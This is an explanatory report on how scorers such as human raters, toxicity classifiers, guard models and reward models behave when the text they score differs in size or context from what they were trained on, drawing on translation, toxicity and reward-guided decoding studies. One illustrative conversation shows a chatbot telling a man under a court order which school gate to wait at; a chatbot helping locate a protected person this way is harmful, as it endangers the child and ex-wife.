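# When a judge scores a different unit of text from the one it was trained on

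## What a unit of judgment is and how units come apart

Much text is scored or labeled before anyone acts on it. Moderators mark forum posts as acceptable or not, software filters check chatbots' replies for dangerous content, and AI developers grade language models' answers in bulk to train the models further. In this report, a judge is any person or model that assigns such a score or label.

A judge learns from labeled examples, and its unit of judgment is the amount of text that each label covers, such as a sentence, one turn of a conversation, a complete answer or a whole task. In use, the same judge often has to score a larger or smaller unit, and it can make mistakes on it even if it is excellent on the unit it learned. For example, a filter trained on finished replies may have to score a reply that is only half written, and a classifier trained on single comments may have to score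 an account with ten thousand of them.

### The judges

Human raters learn from written guidelines and from practice on texts their trainers have already labeled. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as spam and not spam. Its developers adjust it until its output matches the labels on a large set of examples.

A reward model predicts which outputs people prefer or which are correct, and developers use it to select a language model's outputs or to train the model. In the usual recipe, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, a person sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Training then adjusts the reward model's scores, written r, so that the formula

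P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

gives a high probability to the choice the person made. Afterwards the model scores answers one at a time. That is a change from the training set-up, but not a change of size, because both answers in each pair were complete.

When a problem has a checkable solution, developers can replace the preference with an outcome label, which is a single label for a complete solution, usually whether its final answer is right. A process reward model learns from a label on each step and scores each step. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between models that treat an output as one unit and models that evaluate the steps inside it. A general language model can also judge from a prompt that describes the criteria. If nobody trained it to judge, it has no identifiable training unit.

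Guard models label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained one on more than 1.19 million samples, labeled partly by people and partly by other language models. Its streaming version scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) while the language model is still writing. To train this version, the team needed to know where each unsafe response first becomes unsafe, so they built an automatic procedure to find that point in responses already labeled as a whole.

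An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states instead of its text. Developers train only the probe on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Google uses probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A monitor is any judge that watches an AI system at work, and it can learn in any of these ways.

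### Four units in one decision

"What a judge judges" can mean at least four things. The training unit is the stretch of text that carried one label during training. The scoring unit is the stretch of text that the judge's score applies to in use. Context is text that the judge can read but is not scoring. The unit of action is whatever someone deletes, stops or closes because of the score.

A forum might train its classifier on single comments. In use, the classifier receives a comment together with the thread above it and scores only the comment. After three bad scores, the forum closes the author's account. The training unit is a comment without its thread, the scoring unit is a comment, the context is the thread, and the unit of action is an account that may hold years of posts from before the classifier existed. If the forum's owners report that the classifier is 95% accurate, they most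 likely measured this on single comments, so the figure doesn't show how many of the closed accounts deserved to be closed.

Qwen3Guard has the same separation built in. Its main version reads the whole dialogue, but its verdict covers only the latest query or response. When the streaming version flags a prompt as unsafe, the surrounding software determines whether to interrupt the conversation. The Qwen team also found that public test sets differ on borderline prompts. Some allow such a prompt on the assumption that the model will reply harmlessly, while others block it even if the reply might have been fine. The team attributes this to different attitudes to risk, but the test sets also differ in the unit they label. Those that block the prompt are labelling the prompt itself, while those that allow it are labelling the exchange it would probably lead to.

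People who analyse newspapers and speeches by hand have for decades separated defining the unit of text from training the people who code it. In *Content Analysis*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, defining the recording unit is a separate planning task that comes before selecting and training the people who apply the codes.

In machine learning, the units differ mostly because smaller units take more work to label. Labeling a response takes one decision, while labeling every token in it takes hundreds. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ADTGuard*, a paper on a streaming guard, that most public safety datasets therefore label only the response. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that process reward models need more computation and are hard to train. When a judge needs to act depends on other things,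 such as how soon the user sees the text. A filter that waits for the last word of a reply has usually let the user read everything before it.

### How the units come apart

A judge trained on complete texts sometimes has to score parts of them. In reward-guided search, a language model proposes several possible next segments of an answer, a reward model trained on complete answers picks the best one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) calls this difference between training and use a "granularity mismatch". *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) uses r(x, y) for the reward for a full response y to a prompt x, and r(x, y₁:ₖ) for the reward for its first k tokens, which form a prefix. A more serious problem is that a prefix may not have a correct label yet. For example, whether "You can safely mix bleach with" becomes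 good or bad advice depends on the next word.

The reverse happens when a judge trained on parts must score a whole. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a long article is defamatory, and its classifier was trained on single sentences. The newspaper can feed in the whole article, which is longer than anything the classifier was trained on. Or it can score every sentence and combine the scores with an aggregation rule, a formula that turns scores of parts into one score for the whole. The verdict can then depend on which formula it chooses.

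Developers can also build the mismatch into the training data by giving every part of a text the label of the whole. If a response is labeled "unsafe" and a guard must score every token, the easy way to get token labels is to copy "unsafe" onto all of them. Wei and colleagues object that this marks harmless openings as unsafe. For example, when a reply begins with two polite sentences and ends with instructions for making a poison, the copied labels train the guard to score the polite sentences as unsafe.

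In the remaining case, the scoring unit is right but the context is too small. The comment "He finally got what he deserved" means something different under a report of a promotion than under a report of a murder, and a human rater who sees only the comment can't tell which meaning is intended. The rater may well change the verdict after seeing the headline.

Many evaluators now split a vague standard such as "helpful" into a checklist, which does not in itself create a mismatch of units. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) points out that this divides the criteria but not necessarily the text, since ten checklist items can all apply to the same complete answer. The survey also observes that anyone who wants to score step by step must first define a step. A step could be a line of algebra, a sentence or a paragraph, and a judge trained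 on one will meet a mismatch if its users pick another.

### How a whole depends on its parts

The damage from a mismatch depends on the part-whole relation, meaning how the correct label of a whole depends on its parts.

One slur spoils a post. The other forty sentences can be charming and the moderator will still remove it. Here any bad part spoils the whole, and the study of learning under this relation has a name from the 1990s, multiple-instance learning. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) credits Dietterich and colleagues with introducing it, and explains it with molecules. A molecule can take many shapes, and it counts as active if at least one of them binds to the target. Chemists can find out whether the molecule binds but not which shape did it. So the learner receives a bag of shapes with one label on the bag. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016),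 in *Multiple Instance Learning*, write the assumption down for a bag whose items have hidden labels y₁ to y_N:

Y = +1 if at least one yᵢ = +1, and Y = −1 if every yᵢ = −1.

In moderation, "positive" means bad. The post is the bag, its sentences are the items, and the slur is a positive item.

A proof needs every step to be present and correct, so deleting a faulty step leaves a gap and the proof still fails. A post is also acceptable exactly when none of its sentences is bad, but it doesn't need every sentence. If its only fault is a slur, deleting the slur makes it acceptable. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) describes a relation similar to the proof's, called generalized multi-instance learning, in which a bag is positive only if it contains an item for every required concept. The standard example, which Carbonneau and colleagues repeat, is a photograph of a beach. The picture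 must contain both sand and water, because sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be the open sea.

The beach example also shows that a part may have no label at all. *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems* (2018) notes that "beach" cannot apply to an individual segment of the picture, so no method will find the segment that is the beach. A slur, by contrast, is offensive whether or not anyone marked it, so a good enough method might find it inside a post that has only one label.

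In some texts, the meaning depends on the order of the sentences. "The nurse left the ward. The patient's heart stopped." hints at neglect. If the sentences are swapped, the nurse is probably running for help. A judge that labels each sentence separately must give the same two labels in either order, and no formula that ignores order can then distinguish the two texts. Quantity can matter in a similar way. Carbonneau and colleagues mention traffic jams, where every car in the picture counts towards a jam but it takes many cars to make one.

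How the judgment of a whole text relates to its parts depends on the question being asked, not on the text. A moderator who checks a post for slurs needs to find only one bad sentence. If the same post argues that a vaccine is dangerous, a reader who wants to know whether the argument holds has to check every step, and a libel lawyer may care mostly about which statements appear next to each other.

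### One conversation, three verdicts

Suppose a company asks readers to flag any text that threatens someone, or that gives or seeks help in tracking down a person who would not want to be found. One conversation has six turns, three from a user and three from a chatbot.

The user's first message is only the line "Run, and I will find you." The chatbot replies that this is a good line for the villain of a play and suggests moving it to the end of the scene. The user says the scene works now, and adds that his ex-wife has moved to a small town with their daughter and that a court has forbidden him to contact either of them. The chatbot sympathizes and suggests a lawyer. Then the user asks what time the girls come out of the school on Mill Lane, and by which gate. The chatbot gives the time and says that parents usually wait at the east gate.

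A reader who sees each turn alone flags turn 1, which reads as a threat, and turn 5, in which a stranger asks which gate some girls use. A reader who labels exchanges, each a user turn with its reply, flags none of the three, because the threat is a line from a play and the question about the school looks like a parent asking about picking up a child. A reader who labels the whole conversation flags it, because a man under a court order has just learned where to wait for his daughter. All three readers applied the same rule and correctly read the text they were given.

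Measuring error requires a reference, which is a set of labels treated as correct. Here, the third reader provides it by going back and marking single turns with the whole conversation in view. This reader marks turns 5 and 6 as bad and the villain's line as harmless. We can then compare the first reader's flags, on turns 1 and 5, with that reference.

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the judge flags. Four turns are acceptable and the reader flagged one of them, so the rate is 25%. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable texts that the judge does not flag. There are two, and the reader missed turn 6, which makes 50%. F1 puts both kinds of error into one number between 0 and 1. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right, here one half) and recall (the share of unacceptable texts that the judge catches, also one half):

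F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses) = 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5.

Acceptable texts that the judge rightly leaves alone do not enter the formula.

Next, only the unit changes, while the reader's flags and the reference stay the same. An exchange counts as flagged if either of its turns is flagged, and as bad if either is bad. The same rule applies to the conversation as a whole.

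| Unit | First reader's flags | Reference | False-positive rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 1 and 5 | 5 and 6 | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Exchange | first and third | third | 50% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Conversation | flagged | bad | undefined, as no conversation is acceptable | 0% | 1.00 |

The reader's score has gone from mediocre to perfect, though no label has changed. The score for the conversation would also be perfect if the reader had flagged only the villain's line.

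Some authors deal with this by reporting more than one figure. Wei and colleagues give two F1 scores for the same detector on the same responses. Response F1 uses the detector's prediction at the final token. Streaming F1 counts a response as flagged if the detector flagged any prefix of it, so a false alarm in the second sentence counts against the detector even if it no longer flags the response at the final token.

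If a text counts as harmful whenever any part of it is harmful, a judge's error rates on parts and on whole texts can differ greatly. Carbonneau and colleagues give the extreme case, which applies directly to text. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one sentence in each of a set of harmless articles, all a hundred sentences long. Its false-positive rate is 1% on sentences and 100% on articles.

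## How human judgments change with the amount of text shown

In the conversation about the school gate, the labels from one reader who saw all six turns served as the reference, and any different label counted as an error. This assumes that each turn has one correct label and that a reader who sees more text is more likely to find it. Several teams have tested this assumption by giving raters similar or identical material with and without context. In every study, some judgments changed. In research on toxic comments, context made raters harsher in some studies and milder in others, and one re-examination attributed almost half of the changed labels to mistakes or unclear texts.

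### Translations read by the sentence and by the article

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored one sentence at a time from 0 to 100, and the average scores for machine and human translations did not differ significantly. Scoring single sentences was normal practice, partly because of cost. A rater who reads an eight-sentence article and gives it one score produces one data point instead of eight.

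Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience to compare the same system's translations with human ones. Four judged adequacy, meaning how well the English expresses the Chinese original. Another four judged fluency and saw only the English. Each item was a pair of unlabelled translations, one human and one machine, of either a single sentence or a whole article. The rater chose the better translation or declared a tie. To catch careless raters, the team scrambled the words of one translation in a few pairs.

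Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) report the experiment again in more detail in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a split at least this uneven if raters had no preference.

| Question | Unit | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 41.4% | 49.5% | 9.1% | 0.244 |
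| Adequacy | Article | 52.0% | 37.0% | 11.0% | below 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 51.0% | 31.7% | 17.3% | below 0.01 |
| Fluency | Article | 49.5% | 22.0% | 28.5% | below 0.001 |

When raters judged adequacy from single sentences, they leaned towards the machine translation, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they read whole articles, they preferred the human translation. On fluency, they preferred the human translation in both conditions, and showing whole articles mainly shifted votes from the machine translation to ties.

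Raters probably did favor the human translation more on articles than on sentences, although a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other don't prove this by themselves. Leaving out ties, the human translation won 86 of 189 adequacy judgments on sentences and 104 of 178 on articles. If all these judgments were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. They aren't independent, because they come from very few people. The team dropped the sentence ratings of raters who had seen the same text in both forms, which left two raters per question for sentences and four for articles.

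The articles also contain errors that the sentence raters could not have seen. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". In another article, the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" of the first sentence became the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. A fluency rater who sees only the second sentence has no reason to object, because such a festival could well exist. Software that scores one sentence at a time will miss the inconsistency for the same reason.

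Raters of articles in this experiment had more context, but they also scored a larger unit. The Conference on Machine Translation later separated these two changes for translations from English to Czech. According to Läubli and colleagues' summary of its 2019 results, the gap between human and machine translations in average standardized scores was 11–22% when raters scored sentences, 24% when they scored sentences with the document in view, and 39% when they scored whole documents. For this one system, the larger scoring unit widened the gap more than the added context did.

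In 2018 the team only assumed that the human translations were better. For the follow-up, a bilingual co-author checked 150 sentences within their articles, without knowing which translations were human, and found at least one error in 81 of the human translations and 118 of the machine translations. This agrees with the article raters, but the count comes from one person, who also read the sentences in context.

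The follow-up also contains a counter-case, in which showing raters more text helped the machine translation more than the human one. The team ordered a second human translation, which the agency edited heavily to make it fluent. The editing removed some of the meaning, and 62 of the 150 sentences had lost content, compared with 34 of the machine's. When raters compared the two translations for adequacy, moving from sentences to articles raised the machine's share of the votes from 34.6% to 41.0%. The human share also rose, from 46.6% to 50.0%, because raters had more text to judge from and declared fewer ties.

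### Comments read with and without the comment they answer

Most toxicity studies have raters score a single comment and change only the context shown with it, usually the parent (the comment being answered). Raters call a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile by itself, but is a harmless answer when the parent is a request for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". The friendly-sounding "Great argument!" may be sarcasm if the parent was an insult.

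For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues took 20,000 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Crowd workers rated 10,000 of them alone and called 59 (0.6%) toxic. For the other 10,000, they also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion, and called 151 (1.5%) toxic. The two sets contained different comments, so the experiment can't show that the label of any particular comment changed, but random selection makes the sets comparable on average.

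The same team also gave the same 250 comments to two separate groups of raters, one with context and one without. The toxic share was 4.4% without context and 6.4% with it. Nine comments became toxic and four stopped being toxic, so 13 labels (5.2%) changed. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report the overall rise as statistically significant. The direction of the 13 changes is weaker evidence, because a fair coin would split 13 cases at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time. The study also had no second group without context to show how many labels change merely because different people are rating, and with three raters per comment, one vote can be enough to change a label.

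The choice of raters seems to matter more here than context does. Without context, one pool of workers called 4.4% of comments toxic and the other called 0.6% toxic, a sevenfold difference, although both sets of comments were random samples from the same site. Showing context multiplied the share called toxic by about 1.5 in one experiment and 2.5 in the other.

A year later, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reported a shift in the opposite direction. The study used 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, an archive of comments under news articles. Raters had already labelled each post without context, and the team paid five new raters per post to read it with its parent. A post's score was the share of its raters who called it toxic. When raters saw the parent, the score fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed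 the same for 66.1%. Many of the shifts were small. When the team reduced the scores to yes or no, 94.7% of posts kept their label. The paper describes the fall as consistent with the team's earlier work, but that work had found a rise.

All posts in this study have both kinds of label, unlike the 20,000 Wikipedia comments, but the labels come from two separate campaigns with different people and different numbers of raters. Some small shifts in score therefore come only from the number of raters, since five raters can produce a score of 0.2 but never 0.1 or 0.25. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, recounted 9,903 of the same posts, calling a post toxic if at least half of its raters did, and found that the toxic share fell from 7.2% without the parent comment to 1.2% with it. That net fall of six points is larger than the 5.3% of labels that changed in this study, so the two papers must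 have used slightly different thresholds or samples. The number of raters can't explain so large a fall, because Yue estimates that even with infinitely many raters, a majority would call 6.5% of comments in the archive's threads toxic without seeing the parent. A difference between the two groups of raters might explain some of it.

Menini and colleagues had a better control for that problem. They drew on the same group of annotators twice, three months apart, first for tweets alone and then for the same tweets with one to five earlier tweets. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, found that 1,070 labels had changed in this dataset, about 12%, and that 81% of the changes were from toxic to non-toxic. One of them then reread all 1,070 tweets and sorted them by the reason for the change:

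| Reason | Share of changed labels |
|---|---|
| The context was needed to decide | 55% |
| The label without context was wrong, and the tweet alone was enough to see it | 21% |
| The label with context was wrong, possibly because the context misled the raters | 10% |
| The tweet is unclear either way | 14% |

By this count, about 7% of all the tweets needed context, and the remaining changes had more to do with the raters than with the context. However, the sorting was one person's judgment, and calling a label "wrong" assumes that this person knew the right one.

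One likely reason context raised toxicity ratings on Wikipedia but lowered them elsewhere is that raters called few Wikipedia comments toxic to begin with. When only 0.6% of comments are rated toxic, context can lower the share by at most 0.6 percentage points, while more than 99% of the comments can still change to toxic. Tweets and news comments more often contain words that look bad in isolation, and a harmless parent post can show that they are harmless too. Anuchitanukul and colleagues examined 250 of the tweets whose labels changed. Of those that changed from toxic to non-toxic, 69% had a neutral context, and many used swear words only for emphasis. One of them cheered on mongooses for killing snakes, in reply to news of a man found inside a python. Tweets that changed from non-toxic to toxic most often had a hostile context.

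The task may also have affected the judgments. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had noticed in trials that workers tended to ignore the context when given more of it, so they added a question asking whether the parent comment was less, more or equally toxic. This makes people read the parent, but it also prompts them to look for toxicity there and compare the two comments. None of these studies varied the website, raters, amount of context and task wording one at a time, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

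### Language models as toxicity labelers

Researchers used to measure online toxicity mostly with Perspective, a Google classifier that closes at the end of 2026. Many will replace it with general language models. Yue tested seven such models against crowd labels. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and the open model Qwen, labeled all 1.25 million news comments in the main dataset.

The models wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the raters called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, measured against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but not "They're lecturing a fence post".

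This matters for conclusions about whole threads, because people say "you" more often deeper in an exchange of replies. Toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies according to Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels.

The error grew when Haiku also received the parent comment, even though the parent shows that "you" is merely the person being answered. Among replies, the difference between Haiku's trend and the raters' rose from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, and the share of replies Haiku flagged rose from 22.4% to 30.9%. The raters in this comparison had not seen the parent, but that probably doesn't explain the larger difference. On the 9,903 posts whose raters did see the parent, the raters called 1.2% toxic, while Haiku, given the same parents, called 30.4% toxic. In a test without parents, adding an instruction that addressing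 someone is not in itself toxic also made the false trend steeper.

Yue also measured whether toxic comments attract toxic replies, using the reply risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(reply is toxic, given a toxic parent) / P(reply is toxic, given a non-toxic parent)

If 20% of the replies to toxic comments are toxic and 10% of the replies to other comments are, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the parent makes no difference. On the posts that raters had judged both ways, the results were as follows, with Gemma being an open model from Google:

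| Who labels the replies | Without the parent | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Gemma | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Qwen | 1.70 | 0.98 |

When human raters could read the parent comment, they found toxic replies more concentrated under toxic comments than when they couldn't. Showing the parent comment to the models had the opposite effect on their ratings, and for Qwen the connection between toxic comments and toxic replies disappeared.

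Some of this divergence comes from how many comments each judge flags. A stricter standard for toxicity gives a higher ratio even when nobody reads the comments differently. In the whole news dataset, the ratio is 1.96 if a comment counts as toxic when 30% of its raters say so, and 3.72 if 80% must say so. With the parent in view, the raters became much stricter about what counts as toxic and Haiku became laxer, so their ratios would have moved apart anyway. The human figure of 3.36 is also imprecise because those raters labeled only about 120 of the 9,903 replies toxic.

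Strictness is only part of the explanation, though. In a sample of the news threads, Gemma flagged 7.0% of replies when shown the parent, close to the 7.5% of all comments it flagged without parents, and its ratio still fell. Yue found a sort of contrast effect. Among replies that the crowd called toxic, Haiku flagged 69% of those answering a toxic comment and 73% of those answering a civil one when shown the parent, and Qwen flagged 17% and 27%. Without the parent, Haiku flagged 68% and 65%, so it flagged replies to civil comments at a higher rate only when it could read those comments. People can make the same kind of comparison, but in this dataset the human ratio went up.

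### Does more context give a truer label?

The case for showing raters more text is simple. Meaning depends on surroundings, so a rater who sees the surroundings understands the text better and labels it more correctly. For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The added text contains something that bears on the label.
2. The rater takes it in and draws the right conclusion from it.
3. The rater is still answering the original question.
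4. There is a correct label to get closer to.

Context often contains something relevant, as in the examples of the app's name and the "hell out" film, or in any conversation with a chatbot where a harmful purpose emerges only over several turns. However, about 95% of labels stayed the same when raters saw the parent comment, both for the 250 Wikipedia comments and for the 10,000 news comments. Posts that depend on context are rare enough that a targeted search helps. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts these are and had raters check its top 250 choices. Of these, 39.6% were sensitive to context, compared with 17.2% of 250 random posts. The parent also sometimes lacks the context a rater needs. Many of the tweets that stayed unclear referred to events outside the conversation.

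Raters may not use the context well. They may skip it, as the Wikipedia raters did in the trials, or it may mislead them. One tweet called a politician "a disgusting excuse for a human". Raters labelled it toxic when they saw it alone and non-toxic after reading a thread that accused him of sexual assault. The person who sorted the label changes judged it toxic either way. If that sorting is right, context turned about one correct label into a wrong one for every five or six cases in which it was needed.

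The raters who had read the thread around that tweet may also have been answering a different question, which was whether the insult was deserved. Likewise, someone who reads "You're a liar" below an obvious lie might accept it as fair, although the rule was about rudeness and had no exception for accurate insults. The translators who read whole articles were explicitly answering a different question. They were choosing the better article, and an article can be better even if several of its sentences are worse.

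Whether a correct label exists depends on the subject. A translation can be checked against its source, and a name that changes halfway through is a mistake for any reader. Läubli and colleagues still found only weak agreement between pairs of professional translators, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.13 and 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Toxicity is harder to label because its definition refers to a comment's effect on people in the discussion, which depends on what they have read. Someone who follows the thread has seen the parent comment, while someone who gets the reply as a phone notification may not have. If the reply doesn't bother the first person but makes the second leave the site, each person's label is correct for that reader.

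So the correct label depends on the text, the question, and what the relevant reader has seen. Raters should therefore see what the people affected by the text will see, or what the person who has to act on the label needs to know, rather than as much context as possible. A moderator deciding whether to ban someone may need to see the whole thread.

The amount of text shown to raters also changes what counts as a judge's error. The Perspective classifier was trained on ratings from people who saw each comment alone, so it learned to predict how people judge a comment by itself. When Xenos and colleagues compared its scores with ratings from people who had also read the parent comment, its error grew steadily as posts depended more on context. Adding the parent comment to the classifier's input reduced the error on context-dependent posts but didn't eliminate it.

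## Reward models trained on complete answers and used on unfinished ones

Toxicity classifiers such as Perspective receive finished comments, but developers often use reward models to score unfinished text so that the score can influence the rest.

Best-of-N, the simplest way to improve a language model's answers with a reward model, avoids this problem because it scores only complete answers. The language model writes N answers, and the method keeps the one the reward model scores highest and discards the rest. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that Best-of-N can need 1,000 to 60,000 answers to compete with retraining the language model. Reward-guided generation tries to reduce this computation by using the reward model's scores while the answer is still being written.

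### Steering one token at a time

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and drawing one. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, let a small reward model change these probabilities before each draw:

1. The language model lists its most probable next tokens.
2. The reward model reads the text so far with each of these candidates appended, and gives each version a score.
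3. The software raises the probabilities of candidates with high scores and lowers the others.
4. It draws a token, appends it and starts again.

For a prompt x, a text so far y₁:ᵢ₋₁ and a candidate token v, the new probability is

P_new(v) ∝ P(v | x, y₁:ᵢ₋₁) × exp(β · r(x, y₁:ᵢ₋₁, v)),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β sets how strongly the reward model steers. Suppose the language model gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 40%, the reward model scores them 0 and 1, and β is 1. The new probabilities are 36% and 64%. If both candidates had the same score, whatever it was, the probabilities would stay at 60% and 40%.

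Deng and Raffel trained their reward model on both prefixes and complete texts. ARGS, a later method by Khanov and colleagues, uses the same kind of formula with a reward model trained only on complete answers. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024), Rashid, Wu and colleagues argue that such a model's scores for prefixes have no sound basis.

### What the training data leave open

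Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry loss, the usual training objective for reward models. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it is

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))], with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here E is the average over the training pairs, and σ(…) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice.

The theorem of Rashid and colleagues is that a reward model can minimize this loss and still give prefixes any scores at all. A short proof goes as follows:

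1. Every answer in the training pairs is complete, so the loss contains scores of complete answers only.
2. Take a reward model r that minimizes the loss. Define another, r′, that agrees with r on every complete answer and gives each unfinished text any number you like.
3. Every term of the loss is the same for r′ as for r, so r′ minimizes it too.
4. The training data therefore give no reason to prefer r to r′.

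The paper reaches the same result by splitting an answer's score into contributions from its tokens. The score fixes only their sum, so if a three-token answer has a score of 5, the contributions could be 0, 0 and 5, or 5, 0 and 0, or 100, −100 and 5.

The proof assumes that the reward model can tell a finished text from an unfinished one, for instance by a special token at the end. Otherwise "Yes" might be both a complete answer in the data and the beginning of a longer one, and the data would contain some information about that prefix.

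In the extreme case that Rashid and colleagues describe, every token contributes zero except the last, which determines the whole score. This reward model ranks complete answers perfectly. During generation, however, every candidate gets the same score until the answer is about to end, so the language model writes as it would without guidance. The theorem also permits a worse case, in which a reward model ranks complete answers perfectly but gives its highest prefix scores to the openings of the worst ones.

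### How informative prefix scores are in practice

A trained reward model is a neural network, often a fine-tuned language model, that uses the same parameters to score every text, so its scores for different texts aren't independent. It will probably give similar scores to a complete answer and the same answer without its last sentence, because the two texts are similar, even though the theorem shows that the loss doesn't require this.

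Several measurements suggest that a reward model trained on complete answers can also usefully score unfinished ones. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 answers to one prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were substantially correlated. Stopping every answer whose score at 256 tokens was lower than the eventual winner's would have saved about 85% of the tokens and kept the winner. Nobody knows that cut-off in advance, so their method drops a fixed share of the lowest-scoring answers whenever memory runs short. With this method, one graphics processor reached rewards that Best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to reach.

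*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of an answer's first 100 tokens and its final score. This probably overstates how useful partial scores are. Some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, so their partial and final scores were identical. The correlation also seems to pool answers to different prompts. If some prompts get high scores whatever the answer, that raises the correlation but doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

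A better test is whether the scores lead to better answers. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) built answers in fixed-length blocks, generating several candidates for each block and keeping the one with the highest reward score. For prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, it used a general reward model trained on human preferences. GPT-4.1 then compared the results with ordinary output from the same language model. The version of the search that sampled most heavily at the start won 73–80% of the comparisons across eight language models, while Best-of-N with the same computing budget won 62–77%. If the partial scores had been noise, choosing by them would have won about half the comparisons. On 50 prompts, however, scores after the first block had a correlation of only 0.51 with the final score, rising to 0.97 after the third block.

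Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) call the scores of partial answers "chaotic" in *TreeBoN*. They tracked a reward model's score sentence by sentence through answers to 100 prompts and printed two examples. In one, an explanation of variance, the score fell by 6.13 points at the sentence "To estimate the variance of a variable, you can use the following formula:" and rose by 4.12 when the answer began to explain the symbols. The fall makes sense if the reward model scores each prefix as a finished answer, since an answer that stops just before giving its formula is a bad one.

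That explanation doesn't fit everything in the example. The largest rise, 4.47 points, came at the very end with "The sum of the squared differences", which breaks off mid-sentence. Selection may explain some of this, because the answers Qiu and colleagues show were chosen by Best-of-N selection, and a late rise helps an answer be chosen.

They also ran a tree search, which repeatedly drops weak partial answers and writes new continuations of the strong ones. The search won between 50.5% and 53% of comparisons with Best-of-N when guided by an ordinary reward model, close to a tie. When they took the partial scores from a language model trained on preferences instead, it won about 64% with answers of up to 192 tokens, but only 51% with up to 768. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) also found, in mathematics, that an ordinary reward model's accuracy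 on partial solutions varied much more than that of a model trained to judge progress.

Part of the disagreement is about where to cut. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, end a segment when the language model becomes unsure of the next token, which tends to happen when one unit of meaning ends and another begins. They measure the uncertainty as entropy:

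H = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over all possible next tokens v.

At these points, a reward model trained on complete answers was almost as accurate as on complete answers, and its scores correlated strongly with its scores for the complete answers. Cutting at full stops also worked. Li and colleagues got an average reward of 13.44 that way, compared with 12.17 for the entropy rule, though this took about 55% more language-model work. Cutting more finely can be worse. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) shows a token-level reward model giving high scores to some letters of a word and not to others.

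The length of the answer also matters. Li and colleagues worked mainly with answers of up to 128 tokens. Qiu and colleagues tested longer answers, cut them at about a third of their length, and found little correlation between the partial and final scores, even when the cut fell at the end of a unit of meaning. Cutting at the end of a sentence probably helps because the prefix then looks more like a finished answer, but it doesn't show what the remaining two thirds will contain.

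### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose to train the reward model on prefixes directly. They cut both answers in a training pair after i tokens and treat the beginning of the preferred answer as preferred:

Lᵢ = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w,₁:ᵢ) − r(x, y_l,₁:ᵢ))].

Raters compare only the complete answers, and each prefix is given the label of the answer it came from. Copying labels this way led safety filters to classify polite openings as unsafe. It does less harm here if the data are plentiful, because a harmless opening will begin some winning answers and some losing ones, so its labels will partly cancel out. Deng and Raffel had used a similar method, training a model with a squared error to predict the full text's label from every prefix, with more weight on longer prefixes.

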